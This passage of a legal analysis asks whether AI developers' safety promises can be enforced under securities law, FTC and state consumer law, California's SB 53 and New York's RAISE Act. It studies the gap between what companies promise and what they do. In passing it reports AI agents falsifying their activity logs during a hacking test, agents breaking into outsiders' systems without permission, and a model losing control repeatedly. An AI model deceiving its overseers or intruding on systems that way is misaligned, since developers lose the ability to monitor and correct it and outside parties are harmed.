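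Chakravorti objects that the filing counts harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. It would have to cover, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. That would be useful, but if the document were voluntary, the lawyers who edit the filing would edit it with the same worries.

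A warning to investors does not correct what the company tells its customers, so the objection is weaker than it looks. In September an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In its prospectus, the company called its safeguards incomplete. Both statements can be true, since the best safeguards in an industry can still have gaps. But if a salesperson told a hospital in November that nobody could get around the safeguards, the hospital's managers would have no duty to check that claim against 240,000 words of securities disclosure, and the FTC could use the prospectus to show that the company knew otherwise.

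A frank warning can therefore protect a company from shareholder lawsuits while helping its customers sue. This helps enforce claims about how well a product's safeguards perform, but does little to enforce a pledge to stop training at a given level of danger, because a company can openly withdraw that pledge.

Safety claims to customers can also matter to shareholders if customers choose Claude because they think Anthropic is unusually careful. Some public officials already treat the company's safety as relevant to the offering. Law360 reports that New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Anthropic to pause the offering until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development. Officials from five Democratic-led states asked the company to explain how its warnings of catastrophe fit with its plan to go public, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度*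 (2026).

This is only modest evidence of materiality, because elected officials have political reasons to criticise an AI company. Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares after receiving the warnings, but the warnings may still have been material, since investors may have wanted a lower price because of them. Better evidence would be emails in which Anthropic's bankers told large funds that its safety record would win it contracts.

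### The statement of 18 November

On the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published an open letter titled *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Some signatories want to stop advanced AI, while others want to build it as fast as possible.

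According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers said that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. They also accused the company of weakening its safety framework in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

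The first charge is a serious criticism of Anthropic's conduct but a weak securities claim, because the company told investors about both the danger and the plan. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic even tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve self-improvement. A company that openly does something it considers dangerous may be reckless or hypocritical, but it has not deceived its shareholders about what it is doing or the danger it sees.

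The signatories' second charge, that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, has a similar problem because the change is in the framework's public changelog, dated 24 February. An investor would need a passage in the prospectus that still described the old commitments. The lobbying charge could lead to a better claim if the company told investors that it supports strong AI regulation but left out its efforts to weaken particular bills. An investor could check that half-truth against lobbying records. It would also have to be material, and many shareholders might be pleased to learn that their company had avoided a costly law.

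The phrase "safe AI company" is itself too vague for a court to test.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the statement as of early December. Lawyers generally advise companies to say little around the time of an offering, so its silence is not evidence either way. In September, the company defended itself against the researcher who had resigned by pointing to its safety framework and its tests for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities. A spokesperson said it had "always been transparent" that AI would bring both great benefits and unprecedented risks. The prospectus supports that claim of transparency, but disclosing a danger does not show that the company kept any promise to limit it.

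### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, is also a listed company, so its investors can sue over what it says about AI safety. They would find it harder than Anthropic's investors to prove materiality, because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. A false claim about testing Grok might matter little to the value of the whole company, whereas almost all of Anthropic's value depends on its models.

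Section 11 does not apply to a developer until it sells registered shares. Lawyers were preparing offering documents for OpenAI in September, according to Semafor. Until OpenAI lists, investors who sue it under Rule 10b-5 cannot use the presumption of reliance.

An OpenAI prospectus would be a stricter test of the Facebook rule than Anthropic's. If OpenAI told investors only that it "could" lose control of its agents, it would be presenting as a possibility something it has admitted happened more than 80 times.

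## California's SB 53: a statute against false statements about AI safety frameworks

Anthropic's shareholders can sue over false statements in its prospectus, but mostly not over those in its safety framework, which is a separate document. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and tell the truth about it.

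### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, companies that train such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. By the time the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary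 of its risk assessments and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers, large or small, from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their "implementation of, or compliance with," their frameworks.

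Neither ban applies if the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes that every model passed its tests, but never asked anyone, would probably fail the second condition.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but does not have to pay. Late amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

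### Obstacles removed and obstacles left

Under general consumer law, an enforcer usually has to connect a safety pledge to the people who buy the product. SB 53 removes that step because it concerns danger to the public, so the state does not need to show that a customer relied on the statement or lost money. The statement must still be material. The law does not define that word, but a court would probably ask whether the statement mattered to someone assessing the risk rather than to someone choosing a chatbot.

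The law also covers honest promises that a developer later breaks, which are the hardest to challenge under deception law. A large developer that fails to follow its framework violates SB 53 even if it never said anything false. The good-faith exception does not apply, because it covers only statements.

Puffery is also a smaller obstacle under SB 53, because the developer must describe its danger thresholds and safeguards, and a court can compare those descriptions with what the developer did. A vague slogan about safety would probably still not create liability.

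Under SB 53, each developer writes its own framework. The law lists ten topics the framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. The developer can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer can therefore drop a pledge to pause training and still comply with the law if it discloses the change this way.

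The 30-day window for publishing changes to a framework creates a gap. If a developer weakened a rule on 1 March, released a model on 10 March and published the new rule on 30 March, it could argue that it had followed the framework in force at the time. The attorney general could answer that the developer had to comply with the published version, and that leaving the old text online misled the public.

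Private parties cannot sue for SB 53's penalty. They might try the "unlawful" branch of California's Unfair Competition Law, since SB 53 preserves existing remedies. In Rose v. Bank of America (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers use that branch to enforce a banking law under which they could not sue directly. Private plaintiffs would still have to show that they lost money, and no court appears to have decided whether this approach works for SB 53.

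The attorney general also needs evidence from inside the company. SB 53 does not require outside audits, but it protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local.

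### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public test of the law came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it was treating a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time. The company was not certain that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests.

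OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of models rated High in cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not putting them in place.

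Nolan says OpenAI needed the safeguards before deploying the model, but the entry is about use inside the company. The state would have to prove large-scale internal use, which should not be difficult, because the system card calls GPT-5.3-Codex an internally deployed model.

OpenAI replied that the framework requires these safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It relied on the phrase "in conjunction with" in the next column of the same table. That column describes the danger that a model with both abilities could get around OpenAI's monitoring and other controls. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it would clarify it.

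The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. The column listing the safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. A separate table already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for a model with long-range autonomy and any High capability, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity entry would add very little.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense, though, because a safeguard should presumably match the danger described beside it. There is also some evidence that the text was unclear before anyone had a reason to argue about it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, gave the same reading of the entry as the Midas Project but qualified it with "probably".

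Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown any, citing indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts. But the system card says that OpenAI had no robust test for this ability. It also says that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that US government testers saw it keep making progress on difficult tasks for tens of hours. OpenAI could not rule out the worst case for the model's hacking ability and so assumed it, but did not do the same for autonomy.

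The two sides disagree less about which safeguards existed. OpenAI wrote that it was monitoring internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment safeguards.

A lawsuit could claim both that OpenAI lied about its compliance and that it failed to follow its framework. OpenAI would probably defeat the first claim, because it published its interpretation and admitted the ambiguity when it released the model, and the good-faith exception was written for cases like this. The second claim would be stronger, because a judge would have to decide what the framework required, whatever OpenAI believed. The judge might hesitate to penalise a company for choosing one of two plausible readings, or might hold the ambiguity against OpenAI because it wrote the document.

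The state would also have to show that the model's training exceeded 10^26 operations and that the Preparedness Framework was the document SB 53 made binding.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. It appears to have taken no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex by early December. If it sued and the court found a single violation, OpenAI would pay at most $1 million.

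### One framework for the law and another for everything else

On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the dispute began, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designated as its framework under SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026). It also kept the Preparedness Framework, which covers practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic had made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

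This division can leave a company's most specific pledges out of the binding document. Under the Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework describes the same abilities in almost the same words, but lets development continue if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable.

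After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the model involved seemed to meet the Critical definition, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one type of training and began preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). If SB 53 makes only the Frontier Governance Framework binding, it did not require OpenAI to stop.

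The attorney general could argue that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is also binding. SB 53 defines a framework as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, whatever the developer calls them, and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition. Even if a court disagreed and left OpenAI free to ignore the Preparedness Framework, the company could not falsely claim to have followed it, because the law's ban on false statements covers everything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

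SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An official there said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, Mission Local reports. Most categories of incident require an injury, a death or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce it. There is a reasonable argument that this category applied, because OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their activity logs during a test of their hacking ability.

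### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties are close to California's (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*), but the Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeat violations.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it and review it every year | Same |
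| Material changes | Publish them with a justification within 30 days | Same |
| Confidential risk summaries for the state | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
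| Who may sue for penalties | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general |

New York also bans materially false or misleading statements to the state. Its law matters mainly because New York's attorney general can still act if California's decides not to pursue a developer.

### When filings and sales claims disagree

Pao and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Cooley, warn that companies now have to describe the same systems to regulators, investors and customers, and that any inconsistency can lead to two kinds of liability. In their example, a company's official report describes an incident-reporting process for one family of models, but its chief executive tells investors that the process covers every system customers build on its models. The investors could use the report as evidence that the chief executive's statement was false.

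The risk summaries that developers send to California are exempt from public records requests, so investors would have the usual trouble getting them early in a lawsuit, though the FTC could demand them.

Connecticut now requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymous reports about catastrophic risk. Like the reports that Massey's safety committee was supposed to receive, these summaries could help investors prove scienter.

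A defence under SB 53 may fail under securities law. If a developer reasonably but wrongly believes that it followed its framework, SB 53's good-faith exception protects its statement to the public. If the same statement appears in the registration statement for a share offering, the company can still be liable under Section 11, even if it acted in good faith. For a company of Anthropic's size, a $1 million penalty under SB 53 would be far smaller than the shareholders' claim.

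Pao and colleagues advise companies to check their public statements for words such as "all" and "every" and to prefer plain, non-technical language. Nike's supporters objected that liability makes companies say less, and a commenter pointed out that this also applies to SB 53, in a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on the forum LessWrong. But a large developer has to publish a framework and risk summaries even if its executives stop giving interviews.

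### Federal efforts to override state laws

A federal law could override SB 53, but Congress does not appear to have passed one that does by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The FTC has argued that Section 5 displaces state laws that require AI models to alter their outputs, but this argument hardly applies to SB 53, which does not tell developers what their models should say.

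According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act in the first week of June 2026. The same week, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the approach of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill into federal law.

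Developers can also challenge these laws on constitutional grounds. xAI has sued over a different California law, which makes developers disclose information about their training data. Pao and colleagues report that in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law while the case continues, and that xAI appealed.

A federal version of SB 53 could protect the public in every state, but its effect would depend largely on who enforced it. If Congress let only a federal agency enforce it, a developer on good terms with the White House might face little risk of enforcement. If Congress overrode state AI laws without replacing them, but left general consumer law alone, California could still sue over false statements to the public, but it would lose SB 53's rule that makes it illegal for a developer to break its own framework.

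## Five AI company promises tested against each law

SB 53 covers only what developers say and do about catastrophic risk. To enforce other promises, a regulator or plaintiff has to use more general laws, and six questions mattered most in the earlier cases under those laws:

- Was the statement specific? BP's investors could sue over a safety system for "every" site but not over "a blueprint for safety".
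- Was it false when the company made it? In 2014 Facebook announced that apps would lose access to friends' data, although it was giving existing apps another year.
- Whom did it address? Nike wrote to universities whose athletic departments bought its shoes.
- Did it affect a purchase? Kwikset's customers could sue if they would not have bought its locks without the "Made in U.S.A." label.
- Who could sue? A doctors' association could sue Aetna because its staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy.
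- What could a court order? Coca-Cola could probably have obeyed the order Earth Island wanted by deleting a few sentences.

No court appears to have ruled on any of the promises below, so the assessments of how each would fare are the author's analysis.

### A promise not to train on customers' data

In the July 2026 version of its Transparency Hub, Anthropic writes that customers "can choose to opt-out of model training through their account settings". This implies that Anthropic will not train its models on the conversations of anyone who opts out. Nobody appears to have shown that Anthropic has broken this promise.

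In January 2024 the FTC warned companies that sell access to AI models that they could be liable for secretly training on customers' data after promising not to. The warning covered promises made in advertisements, terms of service and online marketplaces. The next month, FTC officials wrote that a business "cannot then unilaterally renege on those commitments after collecting users' data", according to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024).

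These warnings were non-binding blog posts, but they apply ordinary deception law. Anthropic makes the promise to the people whose data is at risk, and its training records should show whether it kept that promise. Customers would have more trouble finding out themselves, unless a model repeated information that only they had given it.

The most likely dispute is about exceptions. Anthropic's 2025 privacy policy lets it use conversations it has flagged for safety review, even if the user opted out. Someone who reads only the sentence in the Transparency Hub would not expect that. The FTC could argue that the overall impression is misleading, though its case would be much stronger if Anthropic used the exception to collect ordinary conversations.

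Anthropic has already changed its promise to consumers once. It used to train on their chats only with permission, apart from a few exceptions, but in August 2025 it announced that it would train on them unless users opted out. It notified users and applied the change only to new or resumed chats, which avoids most of what the FTC had warned about. But the pop-up notice had training switched on by default, while the FTC's January 2024 post calls for "affirmative express consent" before a company uses data for a new purpose. Users who resumed an old chat could also let Anthropic train on messages they had written under the old promise.

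The possible remedy is severe. The FTC has made companies delete models they built with unlawfully obtained data, even if that data was only part of what they used. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, agreed to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos. A leading AI developer would fight such an order much harder, because one model can bring in billions of dollars and the company can't easily remove a single customer's data from it. A judge might find deletion disproportionate if the company had accidentally used a few thousand chats, but the threat would still give the FTC a strong position in settlement talks.

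State attorneys general could bring the same case and seek penalties for a first violation. Customers could often sue for breach of contract, because Anthropic's terms of service also contain the opt-out, which makes this promise easier to enforce than a safety pledge. A paying subscriber could also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), but a free user would have to persuade a judge that losing control of personal data is an economic loss.

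Shareholders would have a reasonable claim under Rule 10b-5 if executives repeated the promise to investors while knowing it was false. News that Anthropic had trained on opted-out chats would directly contradict the promise, so a resulting fall in the share price would be better evidence than it was in Goldman's case. Shareholders could also use Section 11 if the prospectus repeated the promise.

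### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led the team doing this work, resigned and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it 20%. Florida alleges in its complaint that the team received 1–2%.

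When OpenAI dissolved the team, it said it was integrating the members' work more deeply into the rest of its research. It could therefore argue in its defence that alignment research by other teams also counts towards the 20%. It does not appear to have published how much computing power it supplied.

The pledge contains a number, but it is less specific than it looks. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 (an invented figure), the pledge could have meant any of these:

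| Reading of the pledge | What the team should have had in its first year |
|---|---|
| 20% of the chips throughout the four years | 20,000 chips |
| 20% of one year's computing, spread evenly over four years | 5,000 chips |
| The same total, at any time before July 2027 | Possibly none |

A team with 1–2% would have had 1,000 to 2,000 chips, far below the first two readings. Most readers would probably expect something like one of those two readings, because a team cannot do four years of research in the last few months. But a judge would have to reject the third reading to find the pledge broken before July 2027.

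A deception case would therefore depend on what OpenAI intended in 2023. An enforcer would look for a budget from that summer. If the budget allotted the team 2% of the company's chips in each of the next four years, the announcement was probably false when OpenAI made it. If the team was allotted 20% and managers later took the chips for a product launch, OpenAI broke a promise it had meant to keep.

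Even with the first kind of budget, the FTC and the states would have to prove materiality, as Florida would, and a private plaintiff would need to have paid for ChatGPT partly because of the pledge.

OpenAI was recruiting researchers in the same announcement, and they might have a claim outside consumer law. In Lazar v. Superior Court (1996), the California Supreme Court let a man sue an employer that had allegedly used false promises about the job to persuade him to move from New York. A researcher who left a university for OpenAI because of the promised chips could make a similar argument, but would have to prove that the company never meant to supply them.

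Investors may already be too late to sue under Rule 10b-5. They must sue within two years of when a reasonably careful investor would have discovered the fraud, and no later than five years after the fraud itself. OpenAI could argue that the two years began with the press reports of May 2024 and ended in May 2026. Investors might answer that those reports did not reveal what executives had intended. Section 11 does not apply unless OpenAI repeats the claim in a registration statement for a share offering.

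### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic wrote in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet its safety standards for them. It dropped this unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. The revised policy has separate columns for what Anthropic will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*.

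In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says only that it updated the policy to reflect its "current understanding of AI and mitigating catastrophic risk". In the policy itself, it argues more fully that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer paused while less careful ones continued. That is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. An enforcer might ask what the company had learned since then. Anthropic could answer that it had hoped other developers or governments would adopt similar rules, and too few did.

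The FTC would probably start with *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004) to decide whether openly withdrawing a promise is a defence. Gateway sold Hooked on Phonics, a reading programme for children. It promised in its privacy policy not to "sell, rent or loan any personally identifiable information" without explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories to marketers, along with their children's age ranges and gender. On 20 June it rewrote the policy to allow this and kept renting the data it had already collected. It stopped around 1 July, having earned $4,608 from the rentals.

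Gateway settled without admitting a violation. It had to give up the money and get customers' express consent before sharing anything it had collected under the old policy. The case was the FTC's first about a material change to a privacy policy. Howard Beales, the agency's consumer protection director, summed up the rule: "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played" (FTC).

The FTC made three charges, and each raises a different problem for Anthropic.

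Gateway rented out data while its website still promised not to, and changing the promise later did not excuse this. Anthropic would have the same problem if its records showed that it kept training a model in 2025 after concluding that its safeguards fell short. Withdrawing the pledge in 2026 would not be a defence to a claim that it had misled people about its practice while the pledge was in force. Nobody appears to have proved that Anthropic did this.

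The FTC also called it unfair to apply the new policy to old data, because parents had supplied the data under the earlier promise and could not take it back. The injury included unwanted direct mail (FTC 2004), so the agency did not require severe harm. But Anthropic's customers mostly gave it money, which the withdrawal did not put at risk. Monthly customers could cancel in March. A business that had prepaid for a year has a better argument, and the FTC could seek a right to cancel, like the one some schools received from Evolv.

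Finally, Gateway promised to notify customers of material changes, then posted its new policy with no sign that anything had changed. Anthropic promised in 2023 that its board would approve changes to its policy and that the company would note them in the document before they took effect. It published the new version with a changelog. A customer who never visited that page might have missed the change, but Anthropic had not promised to email customers.

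Anthropic therefore probably has a good defence for what it did after 24 February, because it withdrew its promise openly. The Gateway rule supports this defence. Gateway could apply its new policy to new customers as long as it was honest about it, so by analogy Anthropic could apply its new policy to new models.

The best argument against this defence is that a promise to pause has little value if the company can withdraw it just when a pause becomes expensive. Lawmakers may have put off regulating AI because companies had promised to restrain themselves, and they cannot recover that time. This loss is real, but consumer law protects buyers, and lawmakers were not acting as buyers. A state attorney general would face the same difficulty under a general consumer protection law.

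On 12 February 2026, twelve days before it withdrew the pledge, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of $380 billion. If executives had already decided to drop the pledge and told those investors that it still stood, they made a false statement about a specific policy. The investors would have to prove that they relied on that statement and that they suffered a loss, which is hard when the public offering valued the company at about $2 trillion nine months later. People who bought in that offering could sue under Section 11 only if the prospectus misdescribed the policy, since the old pledge had been gone for almost nine months.

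Anthropic has since supported a pause that would be much harder to enforce. In June it proposed a worldwide system for suspending development of the most advanced AI, but only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead. The Star reports that this condition is widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon. Until it is met, Anthropic can keep training models without breaking the promise.

### The White House commitments of 2023

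On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", which means having people attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also promised to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

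*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. When the two disagreed, the whole team decided.

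The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Meta 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores it reports.)

An enforcer could not treat a low score as proof of a broken promise. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. High scores can mislead too, since fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but many of them make no models that produce either.

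The reporting commitment is much easier to enforce, because a company that publishes nothing has broken it. The researchers found that even OpenAI, the top scorer, had not adequately reported its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses. OpenAI could answer that it does publish model reports and that the researchers set too high a standard. A court would then have to decide how much detail the company had promised, with little guidance in the commitment's text.

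The scoring is good evidence that the commitments are vague. The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of 480 decisions, almost a quarter, partly because of the wording. If two people who had studied the commitments closely disagreed about what counted as keeping them, a company could plausibly say it had read them differently.

A company could also argue that the commitments no longer apply, or never applied to a particular model. The July 2023 text covers only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" refers to the date of release, a company with the second-best model never has to test it. If it refers to July 2023, almost every important model since then is covered. The September signatories signed a clearer version, under which each company compares a new model with its own most advanced one.

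The companies also said they intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". A company might claim that SB 53 ended its commitments on testing and weight security in January 2026. But SB 53 is a state law that covers only catastrophic risks, so it does not deal with most of the other issues, such as bias or the labelling of images. The word "intend" is also a problem for enforcers, because a company that sincerely intended in 2023 to continue did not lie by stopping later.

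The FTC would do best to choose a specific promise that a company repeated to customers. Kelley Drye noted that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each described the commitments on their own websites. If a company wrote on its website that outside experts test all its new models, and it released one without such a test, the FTC and a state would each have a fair case. A subscriber would still have to show that they relied on the promise, which few could do. Investors would need evidence that the company's value depended on the testing.

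### The accord of September 2026

The two-page accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is more specific in parts than the 2023 text. It sets out four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an "independent external auditor" or evaluator check it again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

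This is close to what the FTC imposed on Facebook in 2019, which included an outside assessor and an independent board committee. But the FTC must approve Facebook's assessor, who must send the agency every report, and nobody has announced comparable rules for the accord. A company could hire a friendly consultant for two weeks and call the work an audit. The FTC would then have to show that reasonable people expected more from the words "independent external auditor". It probably could if the consultant got most of its income from the company or never saw any test results.

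Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack other systems or enter them in unintended ways, which may be more than any company can deliver. By the time of the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into outsiders' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. If a company told customers that it "ensures" this will not happen, the FTC could ask what basis it had for the claim. The company would reply that the accord uses the word "should" and sets a goal, much as HP's code of ethics did. That reply would probably work for the accord itself, but not for a sales page that turned the goal into a guarantee.

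If a company met the 31 December deadline only by announcing an auditor it had not hired, the FTC and the states would have a strong case. In California, the attorney general could also use SB 53 if the false claim was about managing catastrophic risk.

Five of the six signatories have publicly traded shares, so their shareholders could sue over the same false announcement under Rule 10b-5. The announcement would matter more to Anthropic's share price than to Nvidia's, since Nvidia mainly sells chips. Anthropic's prospectus took effect seven weeks after the accord, so a false statement in it about existing audits could also support a Section 11 claim.

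### How the promises compare

In the table, "strong" means an enforcer or plaintiff would probably win if the company's own records showed that it broke the promise. "Fair" means the case could go either way, and "weak" means it would probably fail even with those records.

| Promise | FTC deception | General state consumer law | Private consumer suit | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
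| No training on opted-out customers' data | Strong | Strong, with penalties for a first violation | Fair for paying customers; weak for free users | Fair if executives knowingly repeated it to investors | Strong if the prospectus repeated it and the shares fell |
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Weak; fair if OpenAI never intended it | Weak alone, but useful as background | Weak | Weak, and perhaps too late | None without a registered offering |
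| Anthropic's pause, before withdrawal | Fair if Anthropic told customers about it | Fair on the same condition | Weak | Weak without a loss | None; the offering came later |
| Anthropic's pause, after withdrawal | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak unless the prospectus misdescribed the policy |
| 2023 commitments | Fair for testing and public reports; weak for the rest | Same | Weak | Weak | Weak unless a prospectus repeated a specific claim |
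| 2026 auditor pledge, missed after an honest effort | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| 2026 auditor pledge, with a false claim to have hired one | Strong if the claim reached customers | Strong on the same condition | Weak without reliance | Fair; depends on the effect on the share price | Fair if the claim was in the prospectus |
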